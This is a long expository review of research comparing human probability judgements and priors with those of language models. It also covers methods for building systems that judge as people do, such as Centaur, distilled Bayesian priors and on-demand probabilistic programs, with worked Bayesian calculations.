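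### Incoherence like people's

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the English weather and half about politics, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. They asked the models separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They combined the answers as Costello and Watts had done with students.

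The models' errors had the same pattern as people's. Combinations with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, those with one extra added term came out above zero, and those with two extra came out higher still. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times, and the answers varied most when their average was near 50%, as people's answers do.

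Both patterns are easy to produce, however. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that someone who answered 50% to every question would produce the first. The second follows partly from the limits of the scale, since answers that average 2% can't vary much without going below zero. The models didn't give the same answer to every question, so their answers contained some information about the events. But the results can't show how the errors arose.

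Zhu and Griffiths accept that the answers fit both the noisy-memory model and the Bayesian sampler. They favour the sampler because a system that predicts the next word well must implicitly average over the processes that might have produced the text, much as the network averages over coins. The theorem behind this argument assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is true of coin tosses but not of words in a sentence. They therefore offer the argument only as an approximation.

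The wording of a question can also produce a human-like error. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, recounts two earlier findings about the Linda problem. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that GPT-3, an early model, committed the conjunction fallacy. A year later, Chadimová and colleagues found that models made fewer such errors on a modified version of the problem when meaningless codes replaced the words that trigger the fallacy. This suggests that word associations caused some of the errors. Such associations may also partly explain why people make the same mistake.

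### Priors elicited from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths also tried to measure GPT-4's priors, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). They used the six everyday topics that Lewandowsky and colleagues had used with people, and ran 100 chains of 12 rounds on each. As in the human study, they generated each new question from the previous answer. The most common values in GPT-4's final answers matched people's on every topic, although the whole distributions sometimes differed. The clearest difference was in the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 predicted more accurately. The comparison is rough because the human results were available only as graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye.

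In another set of chains, about cause and effect, GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in DNA fragments with and without a protein, and estimated how often it would be active in new fragments. If other causes activate the gene 30% of the time, and the protein alone would activate it 50% of the time, the two together activate it 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. The computer used GPT-4's estimates of the strengths of the protein and the other causes to generate the next set of fragments. By eye, the resulting prior again looked like the one from earlier chains with people.

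Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether this elicited prior predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions with different numbers of fragments. It did at best slightly better than a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that activate the gene, the typical error was 0.19 with the elicited prior and 0.21 with the uniform one. For proteins that block it, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26, although the elicited prior's predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers (0.79 against 0.72).

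Iterated learning also assumes that learners choose hypotheses at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that the method can give a misleading estimate of a model's prior if the model always gives the same answer to the same data. In one of the original tasks, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Its chains ended near all heads or all tails, which would imply a prior that nearly every coin is completely biased.

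Cui and Yu point out that a model with no prior could produce this result. Suppose the model always predicts the share of heads it was just shown. After seven heads in ten tosses, it predicts 70 in 100. The computer then simulates ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If eight land heads, the next prediction is 80. The chain continues this way until all ten tosses are the same, after which the prediction never changes. A chain that starts with seven heads will end at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30%. The final distribution depends on the first ten tosses and contains no information about any prior a model might have.

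A simple check is to change the starting number and see whether the chains still end in the same place. The results for coins differed between models.

| Model | Where the chains ended | Did the starting number matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low shares of heads | No |

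GPT-4o's results show that passing the check isn't enough. The model never predicted zero heads, so its chains could leave all tails but not all heads. Cui and Yu attribute the final result to this quirk and the repeated questions, not to a belief that every coin always lands heads.

All the models passed the check on life expectancy, which suggests that the original results for everyday quantities are more reliable than those for coins. But a model that predicted 78 for every man under 70 would pass too, and the chains would make its prior look far too narrow. Cui and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so their results cast doubt on the original coin result but don't refute it. The same doubt applies to people, who would produce equally extreme chains if they repeated the share they had seen.

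### Everyday inferences

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 210 inferences about which most people have never seen statistics, in a dataset called ProbCOPA. Each pairs a situation with a possible result, such as an accident on a highway followed by unusually heavy traffic, or a girl looking pale and her father reading her a story. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each result was on a scale from 0 to 100.

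The averages of these ratings were very stable. When 30 new people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. The ratings for each inference clustered around a single value, so people didn't seem to split into groups that understood the question differently. They agreed most about very likely and very unlikely results, and didn't closely agree on a middling probability for any inference.

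The sampling account could explain this, because estimates from a few imagined examples vary most when the underlying probability is near 50%. But people with different priors could also disagree most about such cases. Each person rated an inference only once, so the ratings can't separate the two explanations.

Kamath and colleagues put the same questions to eight *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each gave 30 answers for every inference. Their answers were close to people's for very likely and very unlikely results, but they rarely gave probabilities near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 gave them a little more often than the others.

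The models' answers also almost never varied as much as people's. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on all 210 inferences. In follow-up tests on 30 inferences, the researchers raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. The models often began to produce endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's. Telling the models to answer as different kinds of people had little effect, and more reasoning never significantly changed a model's median answer.

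The human ratings came from different people, while each model answered the same question 30 times, so comparing their variation is not entirely fair to the models. If ten people always answered 40 and another ten always answered 60, the group's answers would vary a lot even though each person was perfectly consistent. A better comparison would be with one person who answered 30 times and didn't remember the earlier answers. Combining the answers of all eight models brought them closer to the human ratings, but the difference was still much larger than that between two groups of people. The shortage of middling answers is a more serious difference, since it appears in the models' typical answers and not just in how much they vary.

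The models' written reasoning resembles the idea that people judge probability by imagining a few examples and counting. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the reasoning chains and found alternatives in 90 of them. For example, one model listed replacing a flat bicycle tyre or taking it to a shop before estimating how likely someone was to pump it up. However, the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

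### What further training changes

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or to reason towards correct answers, which makes it a *post-trained model*. All eight reasoning models had further training of this kind, which may be one reason they differed from people.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains a transcript of each person's session, including the instructions and everything the person saw and did. In one experiment, people pressed one key for real words such as "seaplane" and another for invented words such as "bunkpunk".

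The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the responses people made. The score for a response is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average score of 0.61, while a model that gives it 0.99 has an average score of 1.39. Both models favour A, but the second scores worse because it gives B a probability of only 0.01.

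Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and the base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The base models' average advantage in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) was 0.11 over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over those trained to reason and 0.07 over those trained to process images. These effects are small, since psychologists usually call even a *d* of 0.2 small.

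The gap has grown with newer models. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models have meanwhile become better at predicting people, so the decline comes from the instruction training.

Excessive certainty doesn't fully explain why post-trained models do worse. Binz and colleagues found that the models' favourite answer matched people's less often after post-training. Excessive certainty alone wouldn't cause this, because a model that already favours option A still favours it when its probability rises to 0.99.

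The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models pick up people's biases from text and that training towards correct answers removes them. This is plausible for a problem like the medical test, where people's usual answer is wrong. But Psych-201 covers many kinds of behaviour, so the overall results don't show how large the gap is for probability judgements alone.

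Binz and colleagues also tried describing the participant to the model before each transcript, including details such as age, gender, nationality, education and any psychiatric diagnosis. This barely changed how well the models predicted that person's responses (by between −0.02 and 0.02). It didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to make a difference. Perhaps such descriptions leave out what matters. For example, it is hard to predict how long someone expects to wait on hold from their age and education, since this may depend on the calls they have made.

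### Training a model on human choices

Training a model further to predict people can also make it more human-like. Binz and colleagues had earlier created such a model, Centaur, by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a smaller dataset with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Training adjusted a small number of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. The original paper, *Centaur* (2024), presents the model as the first foundation model of human cognition.

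Centaur predicted people better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for individual tasks. When Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, its advantage was a *d* of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. The true advantage could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5, but Centaur had clearly learned something that applied to new tasks.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but deny that it explains cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind must identify the mental processes that produce a response, and that Centaur doesn't identify them. They also say that a theory should rule some things out. Serious theories of memory rule out people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur's training method could produce a model that predicted this if the data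 contained that pattern.

This is a good objection to calling the method a theory of cognition. It matters less for Centaur as a predictor, because the trained model makes definite predictions that can be wrong. Orr and colleagues also point out that the model has thousands of parameters for every choice in its training data. Memorising the training experiments wouldn't explain Centaur's improvement on new tasks, though the concern would be serious if it predicted only those experiments.

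Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the "ascription fallacy", the assumption that a system that gives human answers must work as a human does. In one standard experiment they examined, people make pairs of linked choices to earn rewards. Language models without Centaur's training fitted these choices about as well as Centaur did when they received a description of the experiment's structure, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A good fit therefore can't show how a model produced its answers.

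GeCCo, a system that is easier to interpret than Centaur, uses a language model to write explicit psychological models as computer code. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), these models predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Centaur did, without any additional training of the language model.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the broader objection that language models follow patterns in text and don't form beliefs about the world. They argue that any match with human judgement therefore hides a difference in how the answer came about. A person who hears a threat, for example, also hears an angry voice and sees a face, while a model has only the words.

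People and language models do get their information in very different ways. But the coin example shows that a system trained only on records can still learn regularities in the things the records describe. It doesn't settle whether such a system has beliefs, but a builder who only wants to predict people's answers doesn't need to know that.

### Base rates about doctors and pilots

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared people and models on a task that measures priors, likelihoods and posteriors separately. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat experiments that Cao and colleagues published in 2019. The results may not apply to newer models.

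In the first task, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants first estimated how likely the man was to be the doctor. Then they learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and gave a new estimate. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery, half of them before the other questions and half after.

Suppose someone gives a 73% chance that the man is the doctor, and thinks that 50% of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery. If the man performed the surgery, the chance that he is the doctor is 0.73 × 0.5 / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.05), or about 96%. If the woman performed it, the evidence is equally strong, but the chance that she is the doctor is only about 79% because her prior is 27%.

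People's final estimates were close to what Bayes' rule implied from their other answers, unlike the Harvard doctors' answers about the medical test. The models' final estimates were close too, but their other answers were much more rigid. In at least 99% of trials, they answered that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and the final estimate should be 100% whatever the prior. Claude's final estimate was always 100% when it answered the question about percentages first, but typically 95% when that question came last. Question order affected people's answers less.

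In a later experiment, people, GPT-4o and Claude did a similar task about pilots and flight attendants. They then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was, from 1 to 7. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the people and models had just used similar base rates themselves.

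That charge seems too harsh for the models' accuracy ratings. If no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong, so the models' low ratings were consistent with their answers about nurses in the first task. The charge fits people better, because many thought that some nurses do perform surgery.

In another experiment, Person X made the same kind of claim about butchers, firefighters or construction workers. People objected less to these claims than to the one about doctors, but the models gave all of them low ratings. The models' ratings also depended on whether the question mentioned the man or the woman first, which didn't affect people's ratings.

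### Newer models

The incoherence found in 2024 is much weaker in some current models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source of a report is careful, a 90% chance that the report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if the source is careless. The model should then give the report a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% chance of being true.

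Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in *log-odds*, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He also reworded some questions to separate random variation from inconsistency that persisted across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent inconsistency |
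|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (could be zero) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (could be zero) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The two columns measure different things on different sets of questions, so the second figure can be larger than the first. The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. All the models did well when the question supplied every number and had a simple structure. The gaps were often larger when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers and a claim had several parts. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give such claims too high a probability compared with their parts, as people do, but Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them too low a one. Potash didn't test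 people, but they would probably do worse, since participants in Johnson, Merchant and Keil's studies ignored the less likely explanation altogether.

Other tests also suggest that newer models make fewer human-like errors. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's. In one of Jhang's own experiments, models came close to the correct answers on base-rate problems when told to work through the arithmetic briefly. Asking them for several possible answers, with a weight for each, increased their errors. People can become more accurate by averaging several of their own estimates, but they usually make those estimates at different times, whereas the models gave all of theirs in one response.

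These improvements make the models more useful for working out probabilities but worse at imitating people. The best current models would not reproduce the forecaster's probabilities for rain and dry weather, which add up to 110%.

### What matching answers show about priors

A person and a model can give the same probability and still have different priors. The bus learners who started with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) would both give a 50% chance that the bus is on time on the first morning. The second prior is much stronger, but the difference shows only when the learners update on new evidence.

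A person and a model can also give matching answers because they know the same facts. If both have learned the distribution of men's life spans, they will make similar predictions. Pharaohs' reigns are more informative because people predict them wrongly. If GPT-4 had acquired people's expectations about reigns, it should have made the same mistake. Instead, its predictions were closer to the historical record, which suggests that it had learned more from texts about Egypt than from what people generally assume about kings.

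Shared mistakes are better evidence, but only if the model couldn't have found them in its training data. Many texts describe the usual wrong answer to the Linda problem, and a model could repeat it even if it wouldn't make the same error about someone else. A stronger test would use a topic that people consistently get wrong and hardly anyone has written about. It would elicit a prior from both people and the model, give them the same new evidence, and check whether their answers change by the same amount.

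Vitali and Banaji's hospital task comes close to this design, since it recorded each participant's prior and their answer after new evidence. GPT-4o's priors were similar to people's. But GPT-4o gave nurses no chance of performing surgery, so its prior should have had no effect on its final answer. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4o would use its prior as people use theirs.

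## Three ways to build a system that judges as people do

In the hospital task, GPT-4o started with much the same prior as people, but the prior could not affect its final answer. Anyone who wants a system to keep agreeing with people as new evidence arrives must therefore decide what to reproduce.

One way is to copy people's answers. This needs no prior and assumes only that people will answer similar questions similarly. Centaur, trained on millions of recorded choices, is an example, and Psych-201 measures how well such copying works. A second way is to give the system people's prior and let it update, which assumes that people have a prior and revise it roughly by Bayes' rule. A third way is to copy the process by which people reach an answer, such as drawing a few samples from an internal model, but the builder has to know what that process is.

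### Three systems that answer 70%

Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a new bus will be on time tomorrow, and a developer builds three systems that give the same answer. One always answers 0.70. The others start with the priors Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30), which differ in strength as the small and large totals did in Suppes's account of rain. The bus is then late every morning.

| System | Before any evidence | After 10 late mornings | After 100 late mornings |
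|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Matching a person's first judgement therefore doesn't ensure a match on the next one. The builder needs a second answer from the same person to find out how strong their prior is. If the answer falls from 0.70 to p after ten late mornings, the prior's strength, which is the sum of the two numbers in the Beta prior, is 10p / (0.70 − p). An answer of 0.35 gives 10. Strong priors are hard to measure because a small error in the answer changes the result a lot. An exact answer from someone with Beta(70, 30) gives 100, but the result is 130 if they round to 0.65 and 60 if they say 0.60.

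If the person samples, the builder faces a further problem. With eight samples and b = 1, the Bayesian sampler's average answer is 0.70 when the internal model implies 0.75, since (8 × 0.75 + 1) / 10 = 0.70. A builder who takes 0.70 as the internal probability, and puts it into a system that samples in the same way, will get an average answer of 0.66. A system that simply reports 0.70 will match the person's average at eight samples. But if the person thinks for longer and draws 80 samples, their average answer will rise to 0.74, while the system's will stay at 0.70.

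### Putting a prior into a neural network

A Beta prior has only two parameters, but a child's expectations about a language are far more complicated. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a neural network a complicated prior by training it on examples drawn from that prior.

They used *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English allows "under the vase on the table in the library". Their prior gives higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. The training repeats these steps for thousands of languages:

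1. Draw a language from the prior, and generate some training strings and some test strings.
2. Make a temporary copy of the network, and train it to predict the next symbol in the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

McCoy and Griffiths compared the result with an otherwise identical network with random starting weights. On 56 languages that neither network had seen, the ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian model to reach the same score. The network with the distilled prior came close to the Bayesian model. It took at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

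This speed let them train the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, which was too much for the Bayesian model. They measured the network's *perplexity*. A system with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. With the full dataset, the distilled prior barely helped, lowering perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67. In a smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the data, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The distilled network was also usually better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

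Researchers disagree about whether such a network has a prior. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) says the starting weights act like a Bayesian prior distribution. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the trained network differs from an ordinary one only in its starting weights, so these must somehow encode the inductive bias. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) accepts that good starting weights help but denies that they amount to a prior. It argues that the starting weights are a single hypothesis from which learning begins, whereas a prior is a distribution over hypotheses and affects learning throughout.

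In the bus example, suppose a simple learner's estimate starts at 0.70 and moves 6.7% of the way towards zero each time the learner processes a late morning. After ten late mornings the estimate is 0.35, the same as for the learner with Beta(7, 3). If the simple learner goes through the records of those ten mornings again, its estimate falls to 0.17. A Bayesian who rereads the records stays at 0.35 because they contain no new evidence.

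McCoy and Griffiths's network had a similar weakness. They had stopped training it after 6 to 15 passes through the data, depending on its size. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network's predictions of new strings got worse, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

Well and colleagues also tested a language in which every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 As, but predicted the end too early for longer ones. Training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the rule, so it would be right for strings of any length. The original scores didn't show this difference because they covered only the 25 most common strings in each language.

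Stopping training early keeps the network close to its starting weights, so one could argue that it makes those weights work as a prior. Mathematicians can prove something like this for simple linear models, but Well and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't cover these networks, and their objection seems largely right. The network has a useful inductive bias, but the strength of that bias depends on how long someone trains it, so a builder would have to choose the amount of training that makes the network revise its predictions as fast as people do.

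### Distilling a preference for simple concepts

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) compared a network of this kind with people. They trained the network on 10,000 concepts drawn from the prior of a Bayesian model that prefers concepts with short logical definitions, such as "green or a triangle".

They then gave the network a task from an earlier experiment with people. Learners see nine objects, each with four features that can be 0 or 1, and are told whether each belongs to category A or B. They then classify all 16 possible objects. People put the object 0000, which was not among the nine, in category A 82% of the time. The distilled network gave that classification a probability of 84%, and the Bayesian model gave it 95%. A network without the distilled prior gave category A a probability of 52% for every object.

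Across the 16 objects, the distilled network explained 95% of the variation in people's answers and the Bayesian model explained 98%. But this measure isn't reduced when answers are consistently too extreme, as the Bayesian model's often were. The distilled network was closer to people by root-mean-square difference, at about 4.5 percentage points compared with 5.9 for the Bayesian model. The ordinary network was a weak comparison because it had hardly begun to learn from the nine objects. The result shows that distillation can give a network a human-like preference for certain concepts, but not that a network needs distillation to get one.

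### People's descriptions as a store of bias

In both of these studies, the prior came from a model that researchers had written. Kumar, Correa and colleagues instead started with people's own expectations about the 65,536 possible four-by-four grids of red and white squares (*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, 2022).

Each participant saw a grid with one square hidden and chose the colour that square should have if a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next participant saw the completed grid with a different square hidden. As in iterated learning, the grids that appear most often in such a chain are the ones people find most plausible. Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most common grids.

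For comparison, they trained a neural network to fill in hidden squares in these grids, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then had it generate grids by the same procedure. The network's grids had similar statistics, including a similar number of red squares, but reflected the network's biases as well as people's.

Kumar and colleagues then used the grids in a game. The player uncovers squares one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the grids that came from people, but an artificial player did better on the machine-made grids, even though it had trained only on the human ones. What it had learned from the human grids was therefore different from what people know about them.

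The researchers next trained new artificial players to predict, while playing, a numerical summary of a description of the hidden grid. People had written some of the descriptions, often using ideas such as a "U shape", and others listed the red squares' positions. The researchers also used short programs that draw the grid, either with basic commands alone or with reusable routines that another system had learned.

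| What the player learned to predict | Grids on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Machine-made |
| A list of red squares | Machine-made |
| The hidden grid itself | No significant difference |
| Programs with basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs with reusable routines | Human |
| People's descriptions | Human |

Training on people's descriptions made the player better on human grids and worse on machine-made ones, so it didn't just improve the player's general skill. The descriptions seem to contain people's biases in a form a network can learn, which helps explain how a language model could pick up human expectations from text.

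However, Kumar and colleagues measured how well the players did, not which squares they chose. A player could do well on the same grids as people and still search them differently. The method is also hard to extend to richer situations, because people would have to describe far more situations.

### Copied answers and an instilled prior compared

A builder with a small set of human answers could train a system on those alone, or give it a prior first. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) compares these options on several tasks. In one, the *number game*, people see a few numbers from 1 to 100 produced by a hidden program and guess which others it would produce. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the number 20 seems likely and 53 doesn't, while after 60, 52, 57 and 55, the reverse is true.

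A Bayesian model of the game uses 5,084 hypotheses, such as "multiples of 10" and "numbers from 50 to 60". Lake and colleagues trained a network to imitate this model, then trained it further on people's answers about 178 sets of numbers. They tested all the systems on 51 other sets.

| System | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 22 |
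| Network trained only to imitate the Bayesian model | 0.65 | 31 |
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 30 |
| Bayesian model with its prior refitted to people's answers | 0.67 | 30 |
| Bayesian model with its prior and likelihoods refitted | 0.78 | 17 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model and then on people's answers | 0.81 | 15 |

The network trained only on people's answers made smaller errors than the Bayesian model but was worse at predicting which numbers people would find more likely. The network with both kinds of training did best on both measures. Lake and colleagues also found that this combination best predicted people's responses in three other tasks, and that training on people's answers alone gave the worst predictions in all four.

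Refitting the prior hardly helped, even though the researchers could adjust each hypothesis's probability separately. Refitting the likelihoods as well helped a great deal. For example, if the program produces 66 and 78, it might be producing even numbers or multiples of 6. Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers but only 16 multiples of 6, so if the program picks at random, the pair is (50/16)², or nearly ten, times as probable under "multiples of 6" as under "even numbers". This difference leads the Bayesian model to give more weight to "multiples of 6", but most people don't notice it or don't find it convincing. A builder could measure people's prior well and still predict their judgements badly by assuming that they weigh evidence as the model does.

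These results don't fairly test copying on a large scale. The network that only copied answers started with random weights and was trained on 178 sets of numbers, while Centaur started as a large language model and was trained on millions of choices. But for a builder with little data, a rough prior seems a good starting point, even if people don't reason exactly as the Bayesian model does. The further training also lets the network depart from Bayes' rule, so its success is not evidence that people follow the rule.

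### Writing a small model for each question

All of these priors cover a fixed set of possibilities. A prior over rules for numbers, for example, can't help anyone judge whether a canoeist with an old oar will win a race. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people answer such questions by building a small mental model of each situation when they need it.

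They built a system that works this way. It uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to read a story about a sports tournament and write a program for that story:

1. The language model translates the results and the questions into code.
2. It writes down background knowledge that seems relevant, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which things depend on which.
3. It turns this into a program that assigns probabilities to each athlete's strength, their effort in each race, and the results.
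4. Other software runs the program many times with random strengths and efforts, and keeps only the runs that match the results in the story. The answers in those runs give the posterior.

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments. The first two covered tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, and the third covered only tug-of-war and canoe racing. In one of the first two, 78 people read stories with detailed explanations of how strength and effort affect the results. In the other, 80 people read the same kinds of story with most of the explanation removed. In the third, 20 people read stories to which other participants had added a remark, such as that an athlete had taken an energy drink or pulled a muscle. People answered eight questions about each story and gave five guesses per question to show how uncertain they were.

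The system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. The same language model did worse when it answered the questions directly, with or without written reasoning. The difference was largest for the stories with added remarks. For biathlon, which participants said was unfamiliar, the two approaches did about equally well.

The language model often gave too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe story, an athlete's team mostly lost but had one unexpected win. People still thought the athlete was weak, while the language model rated the athlete as strong.

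A calculation shows why an explicit probability model avoids this. Suppose Ash and Kit are equally likely to be the stronger athlete, and the stronger one wins 80% of their races because effort varies. After Ash has won three races, the probability that Ash is stronger is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. If Kit wins the fourth, that probability falls only to 94%, because Ash could easily have lost by not trying hard.

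The results are promising, but the experiment with added remarks used only nine stories, and people's answers were noisy. Llama 3.1 70B is also much weaker than current models. Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to be better both at answering the questions directly and at writing programs, so it isn't clear whether the advantage would remain.

### One probability function or many

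If people build a new model for each situation, a person may have many local probability functions instead of one that covers everything. The program for an ordinary tug-of-war match contains strength and effort but not energy drinks. When someone mentions an energy drink, the system writes a program that includes it, and in one case that program multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. A person with a single global function would already have a probability for energy drinks, pulled muscles and everything else anyone might mention.

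Local models could also explain the forecaster's answers without assuming any noise. The forecaster could form one coherent model in response to the dark sky and another in response to last week's sunshine, then report one number from each.

Wong and colleagues argue for local models partly because reasoning with everything one knows would take far too much computation. Their experiments fit this view but don't establish it. The researchers treat each small model as an approximation to what the person's whole background knowledge would imply, so a global probability function could still exist in principle. They also didn't check whether the same person gives conflicting answers in different situations.

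One of their results suggests that people build different models from different descriptions. When the researchers removed the detailed explanation, people's answers about canoe races changed more than their answers about other sports. Perhaps without the explanation people imagined other ways for strength and effort to affect a race. A better test would be to ask the same person about the same event in two settings that bring different considerations to mind. If both models approximate one global function, the answers should be close.

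### New situations, different people and different wording

An instilled prior can fail in a new situation. Suppose the bus's ten late mornings were due to roadworks, which have now finished. A person who knows this may go back to a 70% chance that the bus will be on time. The system with Beta(7, 3) still gives 35%, because its prior covers only how punctual the bus is in general. A copying system needs examples of people responding to similar news. A system that writes a new model could include the roadworks, but only if it can express how they affect the bus. Wong and colleagues' system couldn't interpret remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example of code for events before and after a given time.

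Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose half of a group has the prior Beta(7, 3) and the other half has Beta(70, 30). After ten late mornings, the group's average answer is 49%, which nobody in the group would give. Both Lake and colleagues and Marinescu and colleagues tested their systems against the combined answers of many people, so their results don't show how well those systems would predict an individual's answers.

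Wong and colleagues simulated individual participants by writing a program for each one. But the programs were too similar, and in some conditions their answers varied less than people's. People also tended to favour a few particular answers, while each program spread its probability more smoothly. Wong and colleagues suggest asking participants what they are thinking about and using that to write each person's program.

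Changes of wording cause a different problem for each route. A system with one fixed prior for natural deaths will give the same probability whether or not a question lists heart attacks and cancer as examples, although people's answers change. A system trained on people's answers can learn this effect if its data include both wordings. A sampler can reproduce it if the builder knows which examples each wording brings to mind.

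A system that writes a new model for each question responds to wording, but not necessarily as people do. When Wong and colleagues removed the detailed explanation of canoe racing, people's answers changed but the system's hardly did. The programs it wrote also depended heavily on the sample programs in its instructions, which the human participants never saw.

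## Whether human priors are the right target

All of these methods aim to make a system judge as people do, but whether that is the right goal depends on what the system is for. For example, students overestimate how long pharaohs ruled. A system that simulates students should reproduce this mistake, but one that helps a historian should estimate the reigns accurately.

### What the system is for

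Human priors are useful for simulating people. A phone company that wants to predict when callers will hang up needs to know how long they expect to wait, even if those expectations are wrong. But it needs more than the prior. In the number game, refitting only the prior hardly improved predictions of people's answers. A system trained on enough answers may not need an explicit prior.

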